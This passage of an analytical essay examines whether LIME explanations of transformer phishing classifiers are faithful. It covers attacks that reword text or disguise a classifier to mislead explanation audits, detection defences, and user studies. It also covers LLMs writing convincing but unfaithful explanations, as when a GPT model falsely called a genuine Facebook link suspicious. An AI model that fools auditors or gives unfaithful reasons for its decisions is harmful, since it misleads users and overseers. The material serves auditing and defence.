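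Automatically rejecting odd explanations would remove the best chance of finding such faults. A developer who tries several explanation methods or kernel widths and keeps the one with the most sensible words will tend to discard the runs that suggest a shortcut. Odd words aren't evidence of faithfulness either, since noise and broken fragments also produce them. Sajad interprets the ordinary classifier's high Integrated Gradients scores for "to", "and" and "in" as a sign that it relies on superficial patterns. That could be true, or the scores could be wrong. The deletion test for "identity" would apply to these words too.

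A developer can test many words at once by adapting the leave-one-out design. The developer would train the classifier on five of the six collections, run LIME on a few hundred of their emails, and list the words with the largest average weights. They would then delete those words from held-out emails in the five collections and from all emails in the sixth, and compare the loss of accuracy with the loss from deleting the same number of random words. Deleting a real sign of phishing should lower accuracy on every collection, while deleting a shortcut should lower it only where the shortcut works and may even raise it on the sixth. If deleting LIME's words lowers accuracy no more than deleting random ones, even on the five training collections, LIME may not have found what the classifier uses, or the emails may contain enough other evidence for the classifier to reach the same verdicts.

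## Whether an adversary can separate the explanation from the decision

Some of the published explanations are probably wrong, but nothing suggests that the developers meant to mislead anyone. An adversary would deliberately try to change LIME's word weights while keeping the verdict the same. A phisher could try this by rewording an email, and a classifier's owner could try it by modifying the classifier. Researchers have tested rewording on transformers, but they have tested classifiers built to mislead LIME mainly on tabular data.

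### When the sender rewords the text

Because words interact in a transformer, replacing one word may change the weights LIME gives to words the sender left alone. Burger and colleagues, who also measured how much LIME varies on unchanged text, wrote a program that searches for such replacements. It could replace up to a tenth of the words, or three in a short text, but not the words LIME ranked highest. The new text had to keep the predicted label and roughly the same meaning.

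The table gives the share of LIME's top words that stayed at the top. The ranges cover DistilBERT, BERT and RoBERTa.

| Texts | Top words counted | LIME rerun on unchanged text | Random replacements | Searched replacements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 5 | 82–83% | 78–84% | 72–75% |
| Symptom descriptions | 3 | 76–88% | 77–85% | 67–74% |
| Sentences labelled for gender bias | 2 | 87–93% | 72–79% | 71–78% |

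For film reviews, the search displaced about half a word more from the top five than a simple rerun did. The order changed more, with top words moving two to four times as far as they did on unchanged text. In the shortest texts, random replacements changed the list nearly as much as those chosen by the search.

The comparison probably overstates the search's effect. Every LIME run is noisy, and the program keeps whichever of many runs differs most from the original. If the scores come from those same runs, part of the effect is chance. A fairer baseline would run LIME just as often on the unchanged text and keep the most different list.

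The rule about verdicts was also loose because it required only the label to stay the same. A rewording that lowered the probability from 0.99 to 0.60 would have passed, even though a faithful explanation should then change. The texts did not stay fluent either. Their perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text, rose to between two and four times its original value.

A changed explanation may still be correct. In a tweet classified as hate speech, the program replaced "think" with "thinking", which already appeared elsewhere in the tweet, and "thinking" rose from fifth to first in LIME's ranking. Because LIME now gave both occurrences a single shared weight, it may have described the new tweet as accurately as the old one.

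### How much depends on the similarity measure

Two follow-up papers counted an attack as successful if the similarity between the old and new explanations fell below a threshold. Burger, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models*, attacked explanations of DistilBERT in batches of 50, then recalculated the results with synonyms counted as near-matches. Burger and Walter (2025), in *Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods*, tried a broader search on 20 texts from each of two datasets. These are the success rates for symptom descriptions at a threshold of 50 per cent:

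| Similarity measure | Original search | Same attacks, synonyms as near-matches | Broader search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same word in the same position | 100% | 96% | 100% |
| Jaccard index | 98% | 8% | 95% |
| RBO, p = 0.5 | 24% | 24% | 50% |
| RBO, p = 0.9 | 8% | 0% | 35% |

The first measure, which both papers call Kendall's tau although it isn't the usual statistic of that name, is too sensitive to be useful. One word moving up the list displaces every word below it, so LIME's ordinary noise is enough to produce a success. The Jaccard index treats synonyms as unrelated words, so it counts a change when the program replaces "vomit" with "puked", even though a reader would learn the same thing from either. When synonyms count as near-matches, almost all of the successes measured by the Jaccard index disappear.

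RBO with p = 0.5 is more reliable, but swapping the top two words is almost enough for an attack to count as successful. In one example from Burger and Walter, replacing "really" with "truly" lowered the similarity to 49.1 per cent. Words with nearly equal weights could swap places by chance and lower it about as much.

Other changes are too large to dismiss. In a short text about dogs and tennis, replacing "play" with "toy" raised the weight of "tennis" from 0.04 to 3.04 and moved it from seventh place to first. But such replacements don't always preserve the meaning. In a description of a rash, the original search replaced "knees" with "hips". The replacement met all the program's conditions, but the new text describes a different patient.

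The broader search succeeded more often than the original on the symptom descriptions (50 against 22 per cent by RBO with p = 0.5) and about as often on the gender-bias sentences (47 against 45 per cent). With about 20 texts in each group, even the larger gap is uncertain.

### What carries over to phishing emails

Many phishing detectors use the same three transformers, so their explanations probably have the same weakness, but the size of that weakness is unknown. None of the tested texts were emails. The two follow-up papers also left out film reviews, the only texts as long as a typical email, because the search would have taken too long. Sajad's example is closer to the real case, but it consists of only two versions of one email, misspelled by hand.

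The search also needed the classifier's probabilities and LIME's explanation for each candidate wording, which a sender normally can't see. These papers don't test whether a rewording found on one classifier also changes another classifier's explanations. The effect of ordinary paraphrase, which needs no search, is also hard to judge from existing work. Sakib, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition*, paraphrased film reviews and computed SHAP values for three transformers. But their score compares different reviews with the same label, so it can't show whether paraphrasing a review changed its explanation.

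Baniecki and Biecek (2023) surveyed more than 50 papers in *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* and found that no published defence clearly addressed some attacks, including those specific to language. An honest owner of the classifier can still check the words LIME displays by deleting them one at a time, because the email's sender can't change the classifier.

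### When the owner controls the classifier

LIME's explanation of the verdict on a complete email is based almost entirely on the classifier's outputs for masked versions of it. For Sajad's example email, the complete text is one of the 5,000 that LIME submits, and it carries about 0.04 per cent of the total kernel weight. If the classifier returned 0 instead of 0.99 for the complete email, but its outputs for the masked versions stayed the same, each word weight would change by only about 0.0001. LIME would therefore explain the opposite verdict with practically the same list of words.

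The verdict therefore doesn't determine the explanation. Two classifiers could give the same verdict on every email anyone ever sends and still get different word weights, because their outputs differ on fragments that nobody sends. An ordinary transformer processes emails and fragments with the same parameters, so its outputs on the two are usually related. LIME depends on this relationship but doesn't check it, and an owner who wants the explanations to look respectable has a motive to break it.

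Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that a classifier could base its decisions on race or gender while LIME and SHAP highlighted harmless features. They used data about criminal defendants, borrowers and communities. Carmichael and Scheirer reproduced the result in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (2022). Baniecki and Biecek list no equivalent attack for transformers on text. The only attack on text explanations in their table changes the input, not the model.

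The principle also applies to email, since a text with half its words missing is easy to recognise. But a classifier built to deceive LIME might have trouble recognising copies that are missing only one or two words without also misjudging real mail. How well this would work on a phishing detector is therefore an open question.

Users would probably not notice an altered explanation. Baniecki and Biecek describe an experiment in which 140 people gave 3,500 answers on whether a classifier had judged film reviews correctly. Some of the explanations had been altered, and these misled many participants.

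### Looking for inconsistent answers

Carmichael and Scheirer test whether a classifier answers differently on real cases and on LIME's altered copies. For any new case, their method finds the most similar cases in a realistic set that an auditor has collected, then checks whether the classifier's answer fits its answers on those neighbours. It then compares how often the answers look abnormal in each group. A higher score means a larger difference.

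| Data | LIME, no disguise | LIME, disguised classifiers | SHAP, no disguise | SHAP, disguised classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 0.11 | 0.30 and 0.30 | −0.02 | 0.20 and 0.25 |
| Borrowers | 0.07 | 0.18 | −0.05 | 0.12 |
| Communities | 0.09 | 0.12 and 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.13 and 0.12 |

The method separated every disguised classifier from every undisguised one, but for LIME only if the auditor set the threshold between 0.11 and 0.12. That range is no wider than the typical variation of about 0.01 between repeated trials, and Carmichael and Scheirer found it on the same eight cases they report. An auditor with a new dataset couldn't know in advance where to set the threshold. The range for SHAP is much wider, from 0 to 0.12, because its altered copies are more realistic.

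They also repaired explanations by discarding the copies with abnormal answers and drawing new ones. On the defendants' data, they scored how well LIME's ranking matched the features the classifier really used. The score was 0.31 without a disguise, fell to 0.23 and 0.10 for the two disguised classifiers, and recovered to 0.30 and 0.31 after the repair. In one of the tests on communities, however, the repair returned the hidden feature only to second place.

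Carmichael and Scheirer acknowledge that realistic samples can be expensive to collect and that the owner may charge for queries or become suspicious of them. They also didn't test an owner who uses the disguise only occasionally, which is harder to detect.

Email adds two difficulties. The method needs a sensible way to find the real emails most similar to a fragment such as "your. your legal.", and there may be no such way. A DistilBERT that wasn't built to deceive may also fail the test, because ordinary fine-tuning doesn't train it to handle fragments. A high score would then show that LIME's explanations are unreliable for this classifier, but not that anyone made them unreliable on purpose.

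### Combined methods and realistic text

A dishonest owner who prepares for one explanation method might be caught by another. Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025), in *SHLIME*, multiplied each feature's LIME weight by its SHAP value and tested the product on the defendants' data. SHLIME's explanations stayed more than 80 per cent accurate until the dishonest classifier's F1 score for recognising altered cases reached about 0.75, then got worse more gradually than LIME's.

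Carmichael and Scheirer's disguised classifiers distinguished real cases from LIME's altered copies with 99 per cent accuracy. Accuracy isn't quite the same measure as F1, but the result suggests that a capable adversary would operate well beyond the point where SHLIME starts to fail. Chauhan and colleagues say they couldn't make a fair comparison because they had no adversary designed to fool the combined method.

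Chauhan and colleagues treat SHAP values as lying between 0 and 1, but a word can have a negative value in both LIME and SHAP, which causes a further problem when the two values are multiplied. If LIME gave "agenda" −0.03 and SHAP gave it −0.02, the product would be +0.0006, and the word would appear to support "phishing" even though both methods count it as evidence of legitimate mail.

Another defence is to make the altered copies so realistic that a classifier can't treat them differently from real inputs. Baniecki and Biecek describe several versions of this for LIME and SHAP, which restrict the permitted changes or use a generator to produce plausible cases. In the reported experiments, they resisted the attack or made it detectable. All were tested on tables, and one was also tested on images of digits. For email, a language model could fill the gaps left by removed words, as LIME-LLM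 does. This would remove the most obvious difference between LIME's texts and real mail, but nobody has tried LIME-LLM against a dishonest classifier.

One of these methods, by Shrotri and colleagues, also compares the ordinary explanation with the restricted one, and a large difference points to a discriminatory classifier. An email auditor could similarly compare an explanation made by deleting words with one made by replacing them fluently. A difference would be a reason to investigate, though transformers that weren't built to deceive can produce one too.

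### What an auditor needs

An outsider who can only ask the service for explanations would struggle to tell whether they describe the model that made the decision. Baniecki and Biecek report work by Merrer and Trédan on the case where a company explains a different, fairer-looking model instead. In theory, requesting more explanations can't prevent this, and in experiments, detecting it took an impractically large number of requests.

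An auditor with a copy of the classifier can run LIME independently, choose the kernel width and try methods that need the parameters, such as gradient length. The auditor must also confirm that the copy is the model that sorts the mail. Even with full access to the parameters, the auditor could miss some manipulation. Baniecki and Biecek list attacks that retrain a network so that its gradient-based explanations change while its predictions stay nearly the same, and such a network needn't contain a separate component for the auditor to find.

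The most useful test would probably use whole emails rather than fragments. The auditor could take real emails, change one detail at a time in fluent language, and record the verdicts. If the edited emails look like normal mail, the owner can't treat them differently without also treating customers' mail differently, so cheating on the audit would make the filter worse. The auditor only needs to be able to submit emails to the working service, but covering many kinds of mail would take many more emails than LIME needs for one explanation.

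### Who would want to do this

A phisher mainly cares about the verdict. The explanation matters to the phisher only if the model has flagged the email and someone reads the reasons before deciding whether to trust it. Even then, the phisher would have to change the explanation without seeing it.

The filter's owner has more to gain. A filter might penalize mail for its language or for coming from a competitor, and the owner may not want customers or regulators to find out. A company selling a filter also benefits if buyers see "password" and "verify" in the explanations rather than the name of an energy company from the training data. Carmichael and Scheirer add that an owner may have more defensible reasons for hiding how a model works, such as protecting privacy or preventing copying.

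Most owners wouldn't need a specially built classifier, however, because users see whatever list the service displays, and the service could display a false one. Misleading LIME is worthwhile only when someone outside the company runs it.

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that people who give explanations have a reason to be truthful if the exchange continues and others can test what they say. A single explanation that nobody can check gives them no such reason. An email service deals with the same users for years, but a user who reads that the word "identity" counted towards a phishing verdict usually has no way to test that claim.

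An adversary can separate a model's explanations from its decisions, but the two can also diverge without one. Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, trained pairs of transformers that differed only in the random starting values of the layers added for classification. The two models in each pair gave the same prediction for the vast majority of texts. Yet for DistilBERT, the quarter of tokens that KernelSHAP ranked most important for one model overlapped only partly with the quarter it ranked most important for the other, with a Jaccard index of 0.64 to 0.75.

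Some of that difference may come from KernelSHAP's random sampling. Integrated Gradients uses no random sampling, but its index was only 0.68 to 0.82 for DistilBERT and 0.35 to 0.51 for RoBERTa. Zafar and colleagues didn't test LIME, which depends on the particular network in the same way. An honest email service that retrains its filter every month could therefore give a user different reasons for the same verdict on the same email.

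## Justifying a phishing verdict to the person who receives the email

The recipient of a flagged email sees only what the service puts on the screen, not the surrogate or its R². The service can highlight words in the email, list them in order of weight or show a sentence about them.

Highlighting keeps the words in context, but the shading can mislead. If the word with the largest weight always gets the darkest shade, "your" looks the same whether its weight is +0.05, as for Sajad's ordinary classifier, or +0.69, as for the hardened classifier after the second edit. If the service highlights only words that count towards phishing, the recipient doesn't see that four of LIME's top ten words had negative weights. A ranked list with numbers avoids both problems, but few recipients would know what +0.05 means.

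*Explaining Phishing Attacks* (Greco, Desolda and Esposito, 2023) describes a stricter kind of highlighting, proposed by Kluge and Eckhardt. The highlighted words must pass a sufficiency test, which means that replacing the rest of the email with other words should barely change the classifier's output.

Greco and colleagues' own tool shows only one reason. It calculates 18 features of an email, such as a misplaced ".com" in a link, and picks one at random from the three that most influenced the verdict. It displays one of two messages the researchers wrote for that feature. They vary the messages because people stop noticing warnings that always look the same. A service could truthfully call the displayed reason "one reason" but not "the reason", because it may be only the third most important.

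### Turning ten words into a sentence

Sajad's program has a small language model, Flan-T5-Small, write the explanation. The prompt contains the verdict, its probability and the ten words with the largest LIME weights. It tells the model to relate these words to common signs of phishing, such as urgency, impersonation and attempts to steal passwords, and to use only the evidence provided. The model then writes one or two sentences. Sajad prints the results for six emails, including these five:

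| Email | Verdict | Generated reason | LIME's words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password warning (phishing) | Phishing, 0.98 | Urgency and "clickbait keywords" | Include "immediate", counting towards phishing |
| Sign-in alert (genuine) | Phishing, 0.59 | Urgency | None suggests urgency |
| Meeting agenda (genuine) | Legitimate, 0.96 | Routine, nothing suspicious | "please" counts towards phishing |
| Follow-up to a call (genuine) | Legitimate, 0.99 | Routine, nothing suspicious | "best" counts towards phishing |
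| Subscription renewal (phishing) | Legitimate, 0.71 | Routine, nothing suspicious | "your" and "subscription" count towards phishing |

Apart from the verdict and its probability, the last three emails get the same sentence: "The message appears routine and contains no social-engineering cues or suspicious tokens." A user who already knows the verdict learns nothing from it about the particular email. The sentence is also dangerous for the subscription email, which is a phishing attempt. The user reads that the email contains nothing suspicious, even though the first word on LIME's list counted towards phishing.

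Sajad describes a prompt built from the verdict and the listed words, not the email, so the claim about urgency in the sign-in alert probably came from the instructions. The claim is true of the email, but LIME provided no evidence that urgency affected the verdict.

The language model makes the explanation more plausible but can't make it more faithful, because the model has no access to the classifier. If LIME's weight for "account" is wrong, a fluent sentence about account theft repeats the error and omits the weight that might have made an analyst suspicious. Sajad set the model to produce the same sentence whenever it gets the same prompt, which makes the explanation repeatable but no more faithful.

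A developer could measure how much the sentence depends on LIME by replacing the ten words with ten random words from the same email. If the sentence stays much the same, it mostly restates the verdict. Showing users both versions would make their ratings more informative. Sajad's 30 volunteers gave the explanations 4.22 out of 5 for being concise and focused, but they had no random-word version to compare them with.

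### What explained warnings do to clicks

Most user studies of phishing warnings have tested messages about links rather than lists of words. In *Explanations in warning dialogs to help users defend against phishing attacks*, Desolda, Aneke and colleagues surveyed 150 people and compared warnings that included explanations with those in Chrome, Firefox and Edge. Most of the explanations were understandable, and some showed potential to keep people away from malicious sites.

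*Can Large Language Models Automate Phishing Warning Explanations?* (Cau, Desolda and colleagues, 2025) cites a later experiment in which explanations reduced clicks on phishing links to 11.8 per cent, from 20.8 per cent with generic warnings. Its own, larger study had 750 participants, who believed they were testing a new email program. Each had an inbox with 12 genuine emails and two phishing emails. A warning opened when they clicked a link in either phishing email or, to imitate a false alarm, the link in one of the genuine emails.

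Experts wrote the explanations for 150 of the participants. For the other 600, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Llama 3.3 70B wrote them in one of two styles. Feature-based explanations named something suspicious about the email, and counterfactual explanations described what would have made it safe. The table shows how often people who saw a warning continued to the website.

| Style, both language models together | Phishing emails | Genuine email |
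|---|---|---|
| Feature-based | 11.0% | 14.1% |
| Counterfactual | 12.0% | 10.0% |

The warning on the genuine email was wrong, so a higher percentage of people continuing to the site is better. Roughly nine out of ten people obeyed this false warning, whichever explanation they saw. With the experts' explanations, only 9.8 per cent continued to the genuine site. People who saw counterfactual explanations were slightly more likely to continue to a phishing site than to a genuine one.

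Cau and colleagues present the low figure for counterfactual explanations on the genuine email as an advantage, but they say elsewhere that a low figure for that email means the warning didn't help people recognise the mistake. The difference between the two styles was not statistically significant.

Clearer explanations didn't necessarily protect people better. Participants found Llama's explanations significantly easier to understand than the experts', but its feature-based explanations had the highest click rate on phishing emails (14.6 per cent). Claude's had the lowest (7.5 per cent in one part of the paper and 8.9 per cent in another). Cau and colleagues conclude that Claude can replace experts without reducing protection. The evidence for this is weak, because finding no significant difference between groups of 150 doesn't show that the two kinds of explanation work equally well.

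These experiments support explaining warnings, but they don't test faithfulness. In the study by Cau and colleagues, the researchers, rather than a classifier, chose which emails to flag and which feature each explanation should mention. The results therefore show how people react to a stated reason, whether or not a classifier used it.

### Convincing explanations that are wrong

*APOLLO* (2024) describes a tool that has a GPT model label an email and write a warning about it. The model correctly recognised an email from Facebook as genuine, but the researchers told it to treat the email as suspicious because a link's text differed from its address. The model then falsely wrote that the link led to a different, suspicious website.

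Twenty people rated this warning and three accurate ones. Their average trust in the false warning was 3.8 out of 5, compared with 4.05 to 4.25 for the accurate ones. When asked what they were supposed to do after reading the false warning, 61.9 per cent said they should not continue to the website, compared with 76.2 per cent for each accurate warning, a difference of about three people. None of the differences in ratings between the four warnings was statistically significant.

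Saka, Vakali and colleagues (2025), in *Judging Phishing under Uncertainty*, gave each of 489 people generic advice about emails, perfect advice, or realistic advice that was sometimes wrong. Advice about the specific email helped more than generic advice, but errors in it could make people worse at detecting phishing.

LIME can also give an unfaithful explanation of a correct verdict. In *Don't be Fooled* (2024), a study of 160 people, incorrect explanations of correct AI advice led participants to infer flawed ways of reasoning about the task, and the damage persisted after they stopped working with the AI. Cabitza and Natali (2024) likewise found that misleading explanations influenced people solving logic puzzles even when the advice was accurate. If a phishing filter's explanations keep wrongly attributing correct verdicts to urgent language, its users may learn to trust calm emails,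 such as the subscription renewal that Sajad's classifier missed.

Written explanations may be more persuasive than highlighted words. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), they were the most convincing kind for people with no experience of AI, whether or not the AI was right. A service that replaces highlights with generated sentences may therefore increase trust in both correct and incorrect verdicts.

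More detail doesn't reliably help people spot an AI's mistakes. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested four ways of presenting advice from an AI that was right 75 per cent of the time. Participants rejected about 28 per cent of the correct advice and 39 per cent of the incorrect advice. Richer displays changed how often they followed the AI, but not how well they told good advice from bad.

People may do better with evidence they can examine themselves. In a fact-checking study, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants still followed 32 to 39 per cent of the AI's wrong predictions, depending on the kind of explanation. They reported using the underlying evidence more often than any other information, including the explanations.

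A phishing team can test whether its explanations help people understand the classifier by asking them to predict its verdicts. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) deliberately varies the accuracy of explanations, then has people who have studied them predict how an AI will classify new cases. For email, the team could ask users to predict the verdict after an edit, such as deleting the word "identity". Users who trust a misleading explanation should then predict wrongly, even if they would rate the explanation highly.

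### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) doesn't require an explanation for every automated verdict. According to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, Article 22 gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people subject to such decisions to meaningful information about the logic involved.

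The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) clarified this right in February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The court ruled that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision (CJEU, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025). The company must explain the procedure and principles it used but doesn't have to disclose the algorithm (Data Protection Hub, *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*).

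Moving one email to a junk folder will rarely affect anyone as much as being refused a contract, especially if the recipient can still open the email. Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 of the GDPR therefore probably don't require an ordinary phishing filter to explain its verdicts. They could require an explanation if a filter permanently blocked a small company's mail to its customers and the owner asked why. The GDPR's other duties, such as processing personal data fairly and transparently, apply to email services either way.

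If the right to an explanation did apply, a list of LIME weights might not satisfy it. Arguing about the word "identity" doesn't help someone challenge a verdict if the classifier didn't depend on that word. The CJEU (2025) suggested that a company could explain how far a change in the person's data would have led to a different result. For email, that resembles changing the text and running the classifier again.

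Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a separate right to an explanation. According to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, people significantly affected by a decision based on a high-risk AI system can ask the organisation that used the system for a clear and meaningful explanation. The high-risk list covers fields such as employment, education, migration and access to essential services. It doesn't include ordinary email filtering, but it would include a similar classifier that an employer used to screen job applications.

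The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that took effect on 27 July 2026, moved the start date for the high-risk systems on this list from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The Act's general start date stayed at 2 August 2026, as SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) notes. It is less clear when Article 86 takes practical effect, because the right depends on the high-risk classification. The date makes no difference for an ordinary phishing filter.

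### A model that explains itself exactly

A service could avoid LIME by using a simpler classifier. In *Adversarial Robustness of Phishing Email Detection*, Ahmed and Pourmoafi's logistic regression classified 98.59 per cent of the held-out emails correctly, compared with 99.04 per cent for DistilBERT. The logistic regression made about 74 more errors on 16,451 emails. It took less than 90 seconds to train.

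The model multiplies the TF-IDF value xⱼ of each word or word pair by a coefficient wⱼ and adds the results to a constant b:

log-odds of phishing = b + Σⱼ wⱼxⱼ

As an invented example, suppose an email contains only "verify", "account" and "meeting", the constant is −1, and all three TF-IDF values are 0.577.

| Term | Coefficient | Contribution to the log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| verify | 5 | +2.89 |
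| account | 3 | +1.73 |
| meeting | −2 | −1.15 |

With the constant, the contributions add up to 2.46, which corresponds to a phishing probability of 0.92. This explanation needs no masked emails, kernel or surrogate, and it is the same every time it is computed.

Even a word's exact contribution to the score can differ from the effect of deleting the word. If the program scales each email's TF-IDF values, deleting "verify" raises the other two values, and the log-odds fall by 2.76 instead of 2.89. The service could truthfully tell the user that "verify" added the most to the score, but it would have to rerun the model to say what would have happened without the word.

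A real email may contain hundreds of terms, so the service would also have to shorten the list. It can do this without distorting the result by showing the largest contributions and the total of all the others. Shortcuts are also easier to find, because anyone with access to the model can look up the coefficient of an energy company's name.

DistilBERT's accuracy was 0.45 percentage points higher, so the simpler model would make about 4,500 more errors in a million emails. DistilBERT also did better on the generated phishing emails, though not on the altered ones. Ahmed and Pourmoafi trained it on only 50,000 of the 65,804 training emails, so its advantage might grow with the full set. The simpler model may well be the better choice for a small organisation whose analysts review every flagged email, but a large provider might not accept the extra errors.

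Some interpretable models fall between these two. Greco and colleagues chose an Explainable Boosting Machine, which learns a separate curve for each feature and adds up the results. The contributions are exact, as in logistic regression, but a feature's effect doesn't have to be linear.

### Tested statements and checkable facts

A service that keeps its transformer can test a statement before showing it to the user. Suppose the classifier gives an email a score of 0.97, and the service deletes the sentence "Send us your card number today" and runs the classifier again. If the new score is 0.40, the service can truthfully write, "Without this sentence, the score falls from 0.97 to 0.40." The statement applies only to this particular edit of the complete email.

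Deleting one sentence at a time takes one extra run per sentence, so an email with 20 sentences needs 20 runs instead of LIME's 5,000. LIME can still help choose which sentences to try first. If the email contains several threats, the program may have to delete two or more sentences together. If no small deletion changes the score much, the service can tell the user that the verdict doesn't depend on any one sentence.

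Recipients can also misunderstand a tested statement. A fall to 0.40 doesn't mean the email would be safe without the sentence, because the sender's intentions would be the same. A phisher with an account at the service could also read the statement and rewrite the sentence. The counterfactual warnings in the study by Cau and colleagues resemble tested statements, but language models wrote them without running a classifier on the changed email.

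Another option is to show facts about the email, such as "The link text shows your bank's address, but the link goes to a different website," instead of reasons for the verdict. The recipient can often check this by holding the pointer over the link. The fact is useful even if the classifier never used it, for example because a DistilBERT received only the visible text and not the link's destination. But the service must not present it as the reason for the verdict.

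The service also has to claim no more than the fact supports. The link in the genuine Facebook email had the text "protect your account", which naturally differed from its web address. The mismatch was real but harmless, and calling the destination suspicious made the warning false.

Wrong facts can do more damage if the classifier uses them. *APOLLO*'s GPT-4o classifier was right on 97.4 per cent of 4,000 emails when it had no information about links. When the researchers simulated misleading reports from link scanners, even the mildest version reduced its accuracy to 44.9 per cent.

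### When the classifier writes its own explanation

A large language model can label an email and explain the label in one answer, but the explanation may not reflect how the model chose the label. A model can write a convincing reason for a verdict it didn't reach, as GPT did for the genuine Facebook email. But Cau and colleagues excluded Llama 3.2 90B and Gemini 1.5 Pro from their study partly because they couldn't get either model to explain why that email was dangerous.

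Kuikel, Piplai and Aggarwal (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Phishing Detection, Self-Consistency, Faithfulness, and Explainability*, tested such explanations with a measure called CC-SHAP. It compares the words that affected the verdict with the words that affected the explanation. The program masks random sets of tokens and estimates each token's average effect φⱼ on the verdict. It then scales the effects so that their absolute values add up to 1:

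cⱼ = φⱼ / Σᵢ |φᵢ|

It does the same for the generated explanation. CC-SHAP is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of numbers, so it is 1 if they are proportional and 0 if they are unrelated.

For example, suppose the shares for "verify", "account" and "the" are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for the verdict and 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 for the explanation. The cosine similarity is 0.43/(0.678 × 0.648), or about 0.98.

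Kuikel and colleagues applied the measure to 20 phishing emails and 20 legitimate ones.

| Model | CC-SHAP, phishing emails | Phishing emails labelled correctly | Legitimate emails labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 0.97 | 40% | 100% |
| Llama 8B | 0.95 | 30% | 100% |
| Wizard 7B | 0.12 | 80% | 95% |

The two Llama models had very consistent explanations but missed most of the phishing emails. When all three models classified a fake Chase Bank survey, only Llama 7B labelled it legitimate, and it had the highest CC-SHAP score, 0.99. A user who took consistency as a sign of reliability would have trusted the wrong model.

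Low accuracy doesn't by itself make an explanation unfaithful, since a model can faithfully explain a mistake. But a high CC-SHAP score doesn't establish faithfulness either, because the measure doesn't check what the explanation means. In the three-word example, the model could write that it flagged the email because of a forged sender address, and the score could still be 0.98 if "verify" and "account" had influenced that sentence. Parcalabescu and Frank, who devised CC-SHAP, describe it as a test of self-consistency rather than of faithfulness to a model's inner workings. CC-SHAP also relies on masked emails, so it shares some of LIME's problems.

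Newer systems check a generated explanation before showing it. *CyberCane* (2026), a phishing detector that looks up similar known emails, compares each claim in the explanation with stored evidence. The researchers tested the checker on 30 plausible but wrong explanations, some of which quoted text that wasn't in the email or cited similar emails that the system had never found. The checker accepted none of these and accepted all nine faithful explanations. An older version that only looked for keywords had accepted all five invented claims of similarity.

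Human checking was less dependable. One annotator marked 28.8 per cent of 260 sentences as contradicted by the evidence, but most of these judgements were annotator errors, according to a later check. If a trained reader who has the evidence makes such mistakes, an ordinary recipient is unlikely to notice a false explanation.

A checker of this kind could have rejected the sentence about "no suspicious tokens" in Sajad's results, because the prompt included words that counted towards phishing. But it can only compare an explanation with the evidence it has. If that evidence is a list of LIME weights, the checker can't test whether the weights are faithful to the classifier.

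### Two messages to a user

For Sajad's example email, a service could turn LIME's results into this message:

> We blocked this email because it asks you to confirm your identity and mentions unauthorized activity. These are typical signs of phishing.

This message claims more than LIME supports. "Because" implies that the verdict on the whole email depended on those two phrases, which nobody has tested. The message also leaves out "your", which had the largest weight, and mentions words that sound more like evidence of fraud. Its second sentence is true of phishing in general, but it suggests that the classifier recognised the phrases as signs of fraud.

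A more careful message would be:

> Our filter rated this email as very likely to be phishing. The filter checks only the text and can make mistakes. When we tested copies of the email with words removed, the rating was slightly lower on average if "your" or "identity" was missing, but we don't know whether these words decided the rating. If you have an account with this company, don't reply. Type its usual web address into your browser and check your account there.

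LIME's results support this version as long as the two weights stay positive when the service repeats the run. The sentence about missing words is accurate but isn't useful to most recipients. If the service has tested a deletion on the complete email, it could report that result instead. Otherwise, it could leave the sentence out and keep the advice, which is useful regardless of why the classifier flagged the email.
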